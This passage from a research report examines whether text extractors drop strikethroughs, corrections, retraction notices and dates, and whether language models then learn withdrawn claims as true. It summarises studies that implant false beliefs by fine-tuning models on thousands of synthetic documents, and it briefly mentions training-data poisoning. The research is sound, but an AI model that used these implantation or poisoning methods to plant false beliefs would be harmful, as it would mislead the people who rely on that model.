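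The models may have learned about more retractions in training than their answers showed. Wrong answers often came with the explanation that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models had checked that text for a notice instead of drawing on their training. Thelwall may have encouraged this by prompting them to answer from the title and abstract.

Three papers in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models had the full text, they recognized the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with Gracia's for labeled passages. Both suggest that models can use a notice in the text they are given, even when they can't recall one from training.

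### Retracted papers with search

A model with search can learn of a retraction only if it finds the notice or uses a database that records it. MIT Technology Review tested four research tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five. The drop suggests that the added data helped, though other changes to the product could have contributed.

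In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent ones. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted, and why.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers included in an overview without a warning |
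|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on databases that are not updated often enough. The right-hand column is harder to interpret, because a tool could avoid a mistake there by failing to find the paper. The sample is also small, and the companies have since released newer models.

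Even the scientific literature marks retractions inconsistently. All 15 papers appear in the study's reference list, but only five of their titles there begin with "RETRACTED". The other ten look like ordinary citations.

Counting how often a chatbot uses retracted papers can be misleading. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots which study had reached a particular conclusion, using conclusions from 93 retracted stem cell papers. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once and ChatGPT-4o did so 74 times, but DeepSeek invented references in 82 of its answers. ChatGPT found most of the right papers and noted the retraction in about half of all its answers, while Grok 3 noted it in 32. The paper's text and tables differ slightly on how many of ChatGPT's answers noted the retraction (47 or 46), and more seriously on how many retracted papers Grok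 used (53 or 69).

Chatbots can also use an author's reputation to guess whether a paper was retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which ones were retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions, and 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted. The rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly identified almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The higher rate for his papers suggests that the chatbots had learned to associate him with retractions without learning which of his papers were retracted.

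In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay identifies user-uploaded PDFs as a blind spot. If someone saved a paper before its retraction and now uploads it to a chatbot for a summary, the file contains no retraction notice. Web search would help only if the chatbot used it to check the paper's status, even though the user asked only for a summary.

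## Publication and update dates

A PDF saved before a retraction was accurate when someone saved it. Many claims on web pages are similar: they were true when the author wrote them and became false later, though nobody withdrew them. Readers use a page's dates to judge whether such claims still hold. Suppose that a crawler saved the Mill Lane page on 19 August 2026. Four kinds of date then apply to it:

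| Kind of date | What happened then | Mill Lane page |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | The thing the text describes | 2 March (the beam falls), 7 March (the bridge is due to reopen) |
| Publication date | The page first appeared | 2 March |
| Update date | The author last changed the page | 4 March |
| Crawl date | A crawler saved the page | 19 August |

The story gives its event dates only as "Monday" and "Saturday", so a reader needs the publication date to work out the calendar dates. Someone who mistook the crawl date for the publication date would conclude that the beam fell on 17 August and that the bridge would reopen on 22 August.

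An update date can mislead without the correction it refers to. If an extractor keeps "updated 4 March 2026" but drops the correction box, the false sentence about three injuries looks as if the editors had rechecked it two days later.

### Claims that expire

Suppose the story also contained the sentence "Ruth Carey leads the council." The present tense refers to the time of writing, so the newspaper is committed to Carey leading the council in March 2026, not in 2028. A reader who finds the sentence without a date will naturally take it as the newspaper's claim about today, which the newspaper never made. "Ruth Carey led the council in March 2026" avoids this problem because it includes the date.

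Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, give a formula for how much a date helps a model predict such facts. Let $I$ be the fact in question (who leads the council), $V$ its value (Carey) and $Y$ the year. The benefit of knowing the year is the difference between the lowest loss a model can reach without it and the lowest it can reach with it:

$$R = \inf_r \mathbb{E}[-\log r(V \mid I)] - \inf_p \mathbb{E}[-\log p(V \mid I, Y)] = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I).$$

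The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the value. If half the training texts name Carey and half name her successor, a model without dates does best by giving each a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the year determines who was in office, a model with dates can reduce the loss to zero. For a fact that never changes, such as Carey's birthplace, $R$ is zero and a date doesn't help.

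### Where a page keeps its dates

The Mill Lane page has its publication and update dates in a line under the headline and in `meta` tags, which browsers don't display, at the top of the file. In the visible line, each date is in a `time` element, whose `datetime` attribute repeats it in machine-readable form. Many news sites add another copy in JSON-LD, a block of structured data for search engines and other programs, and some also put the date in the page's address.

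An extractor that keeps only displayed text can preserve the date line under the headline but not the other copies of the date. Filtering may then remove that line too. C4's punctuation rule deletes a line such as "Published 2 March 2026, updated 4 March 2026". NVIDIA's stop-word filter would also delete it, if applied to that line, because it contains no common words such as "the". On sites that display "two days ago" and give the exact date only in the `datetime` attribute, the extracted text would still read "two days ago" years later.

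Trafilatura finds dates with a separate library, htmldate. It looks for a full date first in the page's address, then in the `meta` tags and JSON-LD, and then in parts of the page likely to contain one. A user can request either the original date or the most recent one. According to *With Python*, a page from an older copy of Trafilatura's manual, the program looks for the original date by default. Going by htmldate's code, Trafilatura would store 2 March for the Mill Lane page and ignore the update.

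When called directly, htmldate has the opposite default. Its code sets `original_date` to false, although its overview describes the original date as the default. An example in htmldate's *Options* confirms the code's behavior, with the library returning 24 June 2019 for a German article by default and 23 June 2016 when `original_date` is true. Two corpora could therefore give the same article dates three years apart if one builder called htmldate directly and the other called it through trafilatura.

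htmldate always returns a single date, without labelling it as the publication or update date. If a page gives only a modification date, htmldate can return that even when the user asked for the original. A full date in the URL takes priority over an update date in the `meta` tags, whichever the user wanted. When the library has to search the whole text, it rejects dates earlier than the page's copyright year. A 2012 article above an automatically updated "© 2026" could therefore be dated 1 January 2026.

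By default, Trafilatura's plain-text output doesn't include this metadata. A builder who wants the date has to request it.

### What corpora store

FineWeb has a `date` field, but it contains the crawl date. A record for the Mill Lane page would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "text": "A steel beam fell from the Mill Lane footbridge on Monday morning. ...",
  "date": "2026-08-19T14:02:11Z"
}
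```

Developers usually train models on the `text` field, which leaves out the date. The preview on Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* shows an empty `date` column for the 2013 crawl in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational quality. One document there still begins "No. 24; Updated March 2011" because its publisher typed the date into the text.

FinePDFs, a corpus of about 475 million PDF documents that Hugging Face released in September 2025, also stores the crawl date separately from the text. The agenda of a student council meeting on 23 February 2017 is stored under the date 30 January 2023. A legal notice from South West Africa, now Namibia, dated 30 May 1975 is stored under 26 March 2023. Both texts contain the real date, as official documents often do.

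A crawl date is normally the latest date on which a page's text could have been written. FinePDFs may be an exception. Its builders downloaded incomplete files again from the internet, but a sample row flagged as incomplete still has the date of the original crawl, so the text of such a document could be newer than its stored date.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' knowledge extends that far. For about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, they collected monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is lower when the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective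 cutoff for Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the month its builders copied Wikipedia. For a RedPajama model it was mid-2019, even though the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. Many had come in through Common Crawl, whose newer crawls contain a lot of old text, and deduplication had missed many near-copies.

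The number of copies seems to matter more than how recent they are. The Pile included the same copy of Wikipedia three times, and the effective cutoff was earlier in a model trained on a deduplicated Pile. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether adding dates would have helped. Low perplexity shows that a model is familiar with a version's wording, but not necessarily that it would give that version's facts as answers.

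Stated and actual coverage can still differ. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) notes that the model card for OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, gives a cutoff of December 2023. However, the model's main training corpus has no documents later than November 2022 from the committee that sets US interest rates.

### Training with dates

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained a model on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" in front of each training example. They took the publication dates from the articles' URLs or HTML. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same articles without the prefix, and nine more models, one for each year.

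The test questions had answers that change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo's team, for example, was Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. Scores measure the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer, out of 100:

| Training | 2010–2018 questions | 2019–2020 questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| One model with year prefixes | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |

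The prefix helped by only 1.6 points overall. Part of the gain may come from the questions, because only the model trained with dates was told which year each question was about. The undated model did better on facts that stayed true for a long time and worse on those lasting less than five years. Dhingra and colleagues call this "averaging". A model that reads in some texts that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and in others that he plays for the Lakers may end up unsure of either.

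Zhao and Zhu ran a more controlled experiment with invented biographies of 25,000 people (more for the larger models) whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. They put "In 2010," or another year before all, half or none of the records, and presented them either in random order or chronologically for each person. They then counted how many training steps each model needed to learn a replacement for a fact. With randomly ordered records, dates made this quicker:

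| Model size (parameters) | No dates | Half the records dated | All records dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 88 | 75 | 73 |
| 350 million | 116 | 94 | 90 |
| 682 million | 118 | 100 | 87.5 |

Adding dates to half the records gave most of the benefit at the two smaller sizes, which is encouraging because many web pages have no recoverable date. But Zhao and Zhu set out to study the order of the data, not the value of dates. The models trained without dates also received their updates without dates, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. The test measures how easily a model learns a new fact, not whether it has learned when the old one was true.

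Order had a larger effect. With chronological records, the models needed only 49 to 55 steps, with or without dates. They specialized in the most recent facts and forgot older ones. Nearby records usually gave the same job for a person, so the year added almost nothing and $R$ was close to zero. When the records are in random order, conflicting values appear close together and the model has to use the year to tell them apart.

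Other recent projects use dates to decide which texts a model is trained on, without adding the dates to the text. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question about a given date, the system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date. This reduced errors involving knowledge from the future by up to 15%.

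*SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on scientific and technical text produced by the end of that year. ChronoGPT is a similar series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. A yearly cutoff keeps later information out, but it doesn't identify which of the 2024 model's training texts are from 2005.

### Adding the crawl date

Corpora already store crawl dates, so a builder could put them in front of the text. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution, although it tested prompts rather than training. The researchers gave five open models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and a collection date, the day someone had saved it. One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version named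 the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins.

The correct answer depended only on the revision dates, but the models did much worse when the older version's collection date matched the question and the newer version's was a day later. The share of correct answers was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower than in the reverse arrangement, and Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77.1% to 28.3%. On a smaller set of pages, the losses were still 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date.

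Oh and colleagues had chosen these dates to be misleading, and swapping dates far from the one in the question had much less effect. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were also much less affected on Wikipedia pages. But when the researchers gave both versions their real collection date, the five open models scored 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than with no collection date, and the drop was statistically significant for three of them. A collection date may therefore do more harm than good unless the model can distinguish it from a publication date. The larger models in Gracia's test used dated labels well, but those labels also identified the correction.

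### Can a model work out the date itself?

Missing dates would matter less if models could infer them from the text. Discussion of a new phone or an upcoming election shows roughly when a page was written. Even the bare Mill Lane story mentions "no record of an inspection since 2024", so it can't be from 2015.

There is some evidence that models pick up on time in this way. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) cites research on models fine-tuned on text from different periods. Their parameters changed in similar ways for neighboring periods, and researchers could interpolate between these changes to handle a period in the middle, which suggests that text contains traces of when it was written. But a model can still be wrong about the current date. In an example from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), Google's image model Nano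 Banana treated December 2024 as the future, although its documented knowledge cutoff was June 2025.

*Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads, small components of a model, that are involved in recalling facts tied to a particular time. Disabling them harmed this kind of recall but not the model's general abilities. The heads respond to phrases such as "In 2004", so the result is evidence that models use dates they are given, but not that they can supply missing ones.

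None of these experiments tested whether a model works out the date of an undated page during training and limits the page's claims to that time. This ability would help most with long documents that contain many clues to their date. The only clue in "Ruth Carey leads the council" is Carey's name, which a model can use only if it already knows when she was in office. Zhao and Zhu's invented biographies contain few such clues, so their results may overstate how much dates would help on real web pages.

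The newspaper published the two versions of the Mill Lane story two days apart, one giving Friday as the day the bridge would reopen and the other Saturday. Even a very good estimate of the publication year couldn't distinguish them.

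## Whether text without its marks is learned as true

If an extractor keeps "Friday" in the Mill Lane story and loses the line through it, a model may learn the wrong reopening day. Five things have to be true before the lost mark can take the blame for such an error:

1. Extraction leaves withdrawn or quoted claims in the corpus as bare text.
2. The rest of the extracted page doesn't show that the author withdrew the claims or was only quoting them.
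3. Training on this text makes a model likelier to state the claims as true.
4. Training on the same text with its marks would have had less of this effect.
5. Enough such text exists, relative to correct text on the same points, to affect models' answers.

The evidence for these premises is uneven. The tools' code directly supports the premise about extraction, and experiments show that models adopt false claims from documents that repeat them thousands of times. The evidence on whether the marks would have helped is indirect, since it comes from experiments on other kinds of warning, and their results conflict. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare models trained on the same web pages with and without the marks.

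### Clues left on the page

Trafilatura's code makes it fairly clear that struck-out words and block quotations usually come out as text without markup, but nobody seems to have run the extractor on a large sample of pages with such markup to count how often this happens.

Some extracted text, such as "Friday Saturday", still shows that something is missing, but "Three people were hurt" gives no sign that a correction box was removed. Finding out how common each case is would require comparing extracted pages with the originals.

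Even an obvious clue to a lost edit may help a model in training less than it helps a reader. A reader of "The bridge will reopen on Friday Saturday" notices the problem at "Saturday" and reconsiders "Friday". The model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so training on this sentence makes "Friday" more likely after "The bridge will reopen on", whatever word comes next. From many such sentences, the model may well learn that two weekdays in a row point to an edit. That would help it interpret a garbled page in its prompt, but it wouldn't reverse the increase in the probability of "Friday".

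A clue that comes before a claim can affect how a model predicts the claim's words. A line such as "A post about the footbridge makes this claim:" may therefore do more than a rebuttal in the next paragraph to keep the model from learning the claim as true.

### One stale page against nine, and against none

Suppose the corpus has ten pages with the words "The bridge will reopen on". On nine of them the next word is "Saturday", and on one stale page it is "Friday". Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to "Friday", with the rest going to "Saturday". The model's average loss at this point is

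$$L(p) = -0.1\log p - 0.9\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{0.1}{p} + \frac{0.9}{1-p} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.1.$$

That is exactly the stale page's share of the ten.

| Probability of "Friday" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

A model that had learned that Friday was wrong, and gave it a probability of only 1%, would have a higher loss than one that matched the proportions, so training would push that probability back toward 10%.

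The answer a user sees then depends on how the software picks words. If it always takes the most likely word, the answer is "Saturday" every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, one answer in ten is "Friday". Either way, the correct pages influence the answer much more than the outdated one does.

Without the nine correct pages, the loss is just $-\log p$, which is lowest when the model gives "Friday" a probability of 1. A model may train on the page only once, which changes its probabilities very little, but a small change can decide the answer. If the model has no information about when the bridge reopens and gives each day of the week a one in seven chance (14.3%), a rise to 15% makes "Friday" its most likely answer.

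Real models depend on frequency in roughly this way. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models answer a factual question more accurately when more documents in the pretraining corpus relate to it, and less accurately when those documents are removed. The removal result matters more here because it shows that the documents themselves cause the difference, and aren't just more numerous for well-known facts.

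Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of contradictory documents by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both a right and a wrong solution. In the main tests, when the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, models of every size showed no preference for the right ones. When wrong solutions made up 60% of the data, the models favored them in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favored them in 90%. These figures are shares of pairs rather than probabilities, so a model that matched the frequencies perfectly would favor the more common solution in every pair.

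Random errors did slightly worse. With one right and one randomly wrong solution per problem, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right one 59.0% of the probability, compared with 50% if it had matched their frequencies. In a similar test with four random errors per problem, the right solution got 36.1%, compared with 20% for frequency matching. A model can learn to work out the right answer to a sum but can't predict a random error. Krestnikov doesn't claim to have established why right answers get more probability than their frequency would give them.

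The reopening day is more like the consistent false rule. A model can't calculate from the rest of the text that Saturday is right, so it has little except frequency to rely on. Krestnikov found the same lack of preference in Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" had become "Japan" and every "Paris" had become "Tokyo". The one exception was a false rule for multiplication, where the models favored the correct answers (55.6% to 44.4%), so a consistent error can still be less likely to be learned than the truth. The largest of these models had about 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

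### Documents written to mislead

Experiments with invented documents give the best evidence that models learn claims in their training text as true. Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write documents that presuppose a false claim, then fine-tuned other models on them as if they were more web text. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, worked for all but the most implausible claims.

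In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deeply models hold such beliefs. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news events to a law of gravity in which force weakens with the cube of distance. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary pages from C4 and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually one claim at a time.

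One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when 350°F is standard. To test whether the trained models would use the claim without being asked about it, the researchers requested code for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature. The models mostly followed the false claims in such tasks, though less often when the claims were absurd.

The beliefs also persisted when challenged. Telling the model in the prompt that its recent training had included something false, and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles, only slightly lowered its agreement with the false claims. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, and the trained model often argued back with details from the invented documents. Belief in the gravity claim was weaker. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but could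 identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it.

Plausible claims were the easiest to implant. A claim's probability before training predicted fairly well how often the model would adopt it ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures). The researchers also put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the false claims from the true ones. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five plausible ones about earlier events.

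Withdrawn newspaper claims are usually plausible in this way. It is no harder to believe that a falling beam hurt three people than that it hurt nobody, and a model has learned nothing about Mill Lane that would contradict the claim.

Claims learned in training also seem to be more robust than claims in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared 25 models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one false fact, with a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied. Training a model to accept its prompt worked better than ordinary prompting, but the resulting beliefs were easier to overturn by argument than those learned from the documents.

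None of this proves that the models believe anything. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing belief. It suggests testing harmful claims, because a model might refuse to role-play belief in those. The distinction makes little difference to someone who asks when the bridge reopens, since the model answers "Friday" in both cases.

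### From 40,000 documents to one sentence

A struck-out word in a web corpus is a very different thing from a campaign of 40,000 documents.

| | A claim implanted by Slocum and colleagues | A withdrawn claim in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the claim | 40,000 | Often one, or a few copies |
| Share of the training text | Half of the documents | One 500-token page in 15 trillion tokens is one part in 30 billion |
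| Support for the claim | Varied documents with background and consequences | Usually a single sentence |
| Time of training | After all other training | During pretraining, with other stages to follow |

Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to adopt the false claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens). A single stale page is thousands of times less text than that, so the experiment can't show that a model would learn anything from it.

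The threshold might be lower for Mill Lane, because many of the implanted claims had to displace something the model already knew. The number of documents may also matter more than their share of the corpus. Krestnikov cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of documents needed to deliberately poison a model's training data stays nearly constant across model sizes. Poisoners typically use a rare phrase that no other text competes with, which resembles the case where a single stale page has no competing page. Still, their attacks need many documents, and the newspaper has only one.

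Copies can close part of the gap. If a hundred sites republished the story before the correction, the corpus contains the false sentence up to a hundred times, minus any copies that deduplication removes. For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer documents without loss by training on each one several times. But when they replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one text, the model answered direct questions about as well but was much worse at applying the claim to related matters. A model trained on many copies of the stale story might therefore tell a user that three people were hurt and still leave the footbridge off a list of accidents with injuries.

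Evidence from real corpora is thin. Gracia's attempt to trace one model's preferences to errors in a legal dataset found no effect.

#### Repairs in later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This later training could correct errors the model learned from web text. The experiments with invented documents can't rule this out, because Slocum and colleagues implanted their claims in a model that had already had this training, and no further training followed that might have removed them.

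But a later stage of training can correct a claim only if someone has noticed the error or the right answer is in the new data. Developers have good reason to look for and correct errors about vaccines, but not about the reopening of a footbridge. Thelwall and colleagues saw extra caution in ChatGPT's answers about some health claims from retracted papers, which fits this pattern.

Later training can provide a more general remedy by teaching a model to admit when it doesn't know. A model that had seen the Mill Lane story once could then decline to name a day. The models that Gracia questioned about EU law almost never admitted ignorance. Web search is another remedy, provided the search tool's own extractor keeps the correction box.

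### Whether the marks would have helped

If the extractor had kept the strikethrough on the stale page among the ten, that page would read "The bridge will reopen on ~~Friday~~ Saturday", with the tildes typed out. After "The bridge will reopen on", the next token would be "Saturday" on nine pages and a pair of tildes on one, and "Friday" would appear only after the tildes. A model that treated every context separately would never answer "Friday" unless it had first produced the tildes.

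Real models apply what they learn from one sentence to similar ones, which is why they can answer questions phrased in new words. Some of what a model learns about "Friday" after the tildes will carry over to the plain sentence, and how useful the mark is depends on how much carries over.

Early experiments suggested that models can learn which sources are reliable. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on contradictory descriptions of invented chatbots, attributed to two news sources. Examples of the chatbots' behavior matched only one source's descriptions, and the models came to rely on that source for other chatbots too.

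In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used random strings as source labels so that the labels would have no prior meaning. They took questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and gave most of the people random aliases. Short definitions, each beginning with a source label, linked an alias to a name. Definitions with one label always agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and those with the other label never did.

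The second round of training used only new definitions. Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable label. Since the labels were random strings, it must have learned the difference in the first round. The effect was small but statistically clear. It became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

However, when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a label it had never seen worked better than those with the reliable label. The researchers couldn't explain this. When the label came at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared on the direct question and was weaker on the others. If editorial marks behave the same way, a correction at the foot of a story would have less effect than one in the headline.

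Models also acquire preferences during pretraining. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. After training on both, LLaMA2-7B favored the facts from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text in 63.9% of comparisons, and the facts from correctly spelled text over those from misspelled text in 59.5%.

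To find the source of such preferences, the researchers attributed other biographies to made-up newspapers and varied how often each group of newspapers agreed with the rest of the data. The model came to prefer the group that agreed with the majority. This suggests that if struck-out claims usually contradict other pages, a model could learn to give them less weight without anyone explaining what a strikethrough means.

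On the web, however, the signal would be much weaker than in these experiments. People strike out old prices, finished tasks and jokes, few of which contradict anything, and quoted claims are often true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the difference between their two labels shrank as the labels became less reliable.

In later experiments, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. The attribution did not change how strongly the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered adoption on some tests, but this changed much more of the text than changing the names did. When thousands of documents make the same claim, an apparently weak source seems to do little to stop a model from adopting it.

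In the most worrying result, researchers fine-tuned models on documents that began and ended with notices labeling them as fiction. When asked later, the models correctly called the claims fictional only about 9% of the time, an effect known as negation neglect. The same models can learn to treat a claim as fiction, because the figure rose to about 91% when the researchers removed the notices and used a separate learned program to modify the updates to the model's parameters. Ordinary training on a warning and a claim together evidently teaches the claim much better than the warning.

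This is the closest to a direct test, and it counts against the premise, but it isn't conclusive. The models had seen many documents about the same claim, whereas a web page might contain only one struck-out word. A notice around a whole document is also further from the claim than a pair of tildes. And a 9% recognition rate doesn't show how much worse the models would have done without the notices, which is the relevant comparison.

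Models may well learn the claims inside strikethroughs and quotation marks even when the marks are present in training text. If so, restoring lost marks would do little to prevent it. The same doubt applies to metadata conditioning, which puts a document's source or date before its text. Gracia's work with dated versions of EU laws showed that models can use such labels well in a prompt, but this is a different skill from learning less from a labelled document during training.

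Unlike tildes, a correction notice can help even if models ignore the heading "Correction". "Nobody was hurt when the beam fell" states the correct claim, so keeping the box would add one more page that makes that claim. A notice that only repeats the error, such as "An earlier version reported three injuries", might instead add a page that makes the false claim. Deleting withdrawn words before training also avoids the problem, since the model then doesn't need to understand that they were withdrawn.

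### How common the marks are

Counts of HTML elements offer a rough idea of how much marked text there is. In an August 2018 crawl of 1.29 million home pages, elements for strikethrough were rare:

| Element | Share of pages with it | Average number on those pages |
|---|---|---|
| `s` | 0.70% | 8.2 |
| `del` | 0.63% | 13.6 |
| `strike` | 0.42% | 10.4 |
| `q` | 0.25% | 5.8 |
| `blockquote` | 6.21% | 4.2 |
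| `ins` | 11.20% | 3.4 |

At most 1.75% of the pages had any of the three strikethrough elements, and the true figure is lower if some pages had more than one. More recent figures are less detailed. HTTP Archive's *Markup* (2024), a chapter of its yearly report on the web, covers inner pages as well as home pages. It lists `strike` in a group of obsolete elements that each appear on between 0.1% and 0.9% of mobile pages, and reports that the use of obsolete elements is slowly declining.

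The figure for `ins` shows that counts of such elements can overstate how often pages mark edits. It was on almost 18 times as many pages as `del`, but the two would be about equally common if authors used `ins` mainly for edits. The likely reason is that Google's advertising code puts ads in `ins` elements. Advanced Web Ranking's *HTML Study* found 10.5 million elements for marking edits on 11.3 million pages in October 2020, or nearly one per page. If `del` and `ins` occurred in the same proportions as in 2018, only about 1.9 million of those were deletions.

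Many of the deletions are probably old prices. WooCommerce, a popular program for online shops, uses `del` for the price before a discount and `ins` for the new one. An average of almost 14 `del` elements per page fits a shop with a dozen items on sale better than a writer correcting a text, although a few pages with hundreds of deletions could also produce it. A model that learned all those old prices as current would be wrong about many discounts, though most of the discounts would have ended before anyone asked about them.

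The counts are too low in other ways. They leave out lines drawn with CSS and indented paragraphs that only look like quotations. Home pages are also a poor place to look for corrections, which appear on individual articles and have no element of their own. In 2018, 17% of the pages had an `aside`, which can hold a correction, but nearly all of those must have been ordinary side boxes.

Even if someone could measure the total amount of struck-out text, it wouldn't show whether a model learns a particular withdrawn claim as true. As the example of the ten pages shows, what a model learns about the footbridge depends on how many pages give each day for that bridge, not on millions of struck-out prices elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 9.7 billion web documents in Dolma 3 after deduplication contain struck-out text, and that one in a thousand of those has a withdrawn factual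 claim that no other page corrects. Those 97,000 claims would be a negligible part of the corpus, and almost no question would touch on any of them. But for a question that did, the corpus would contain no correct page to outweigh the outdated one.

To get a useful count, a researcher could collect published corrections, search a corpus for the old and new versions of each claim, and compare the numbers. Gracia came close to this with internet standards, and found corrected wording for very few of the copied errors. The result shows that on obscure subjects the correct version can be almost absent from a corpus, but it has no bearing on lost strikethroughs, since the errata were separate documents.

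## Why extractors drop the marks, and what keeping them would take

Dataset builders choose extractors using tests that barely penalize losing editorial marks. A tool that turns "~~Friday~~ Saturday" into "Friday Saturday" scores the same, or almost the same, as one that keeps the strikethrough, so developers have little reason to fix the problem or even notice it.

### How builders choose an extractor

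The oldest kind of test compares a tool's output with text that people have selected by hand. Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms*, ran 14 extractors on 3,985 pages from eight older datasets. Their score uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In simplified form, for an output $C$ and a human selection $T$,

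$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}(T, C)}{|C|}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}(T, C)}{|T|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Precision falls when an extractor keeps junk, and recall falls when it misses content. According to Trafilatura's *Evaluation*, Readability had the best median score of any single tool, and trafilatura had the best mean. Bevendorff and colleagues defined the target as unstructured running text, so the correct output never included formatting. They also complained that the available datasets were small and dated, and that nobody had clearly defined "main content".

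Speed matters because a crawl contains billions of pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, timed the tools on about 900,000 pages. Resiliparse processed 4.55 megabytes per second on each processor core, and trafilatura 0.56. Resiliparse also kept about 10% more text, including some section titles and dates.

Builders also count how many tokens remain after filtering. Li and colleagues started from one set of raw pages and got 39 billion tokens with Resiliparse, 27 billion with trafilatura and 25 billion with jusText.

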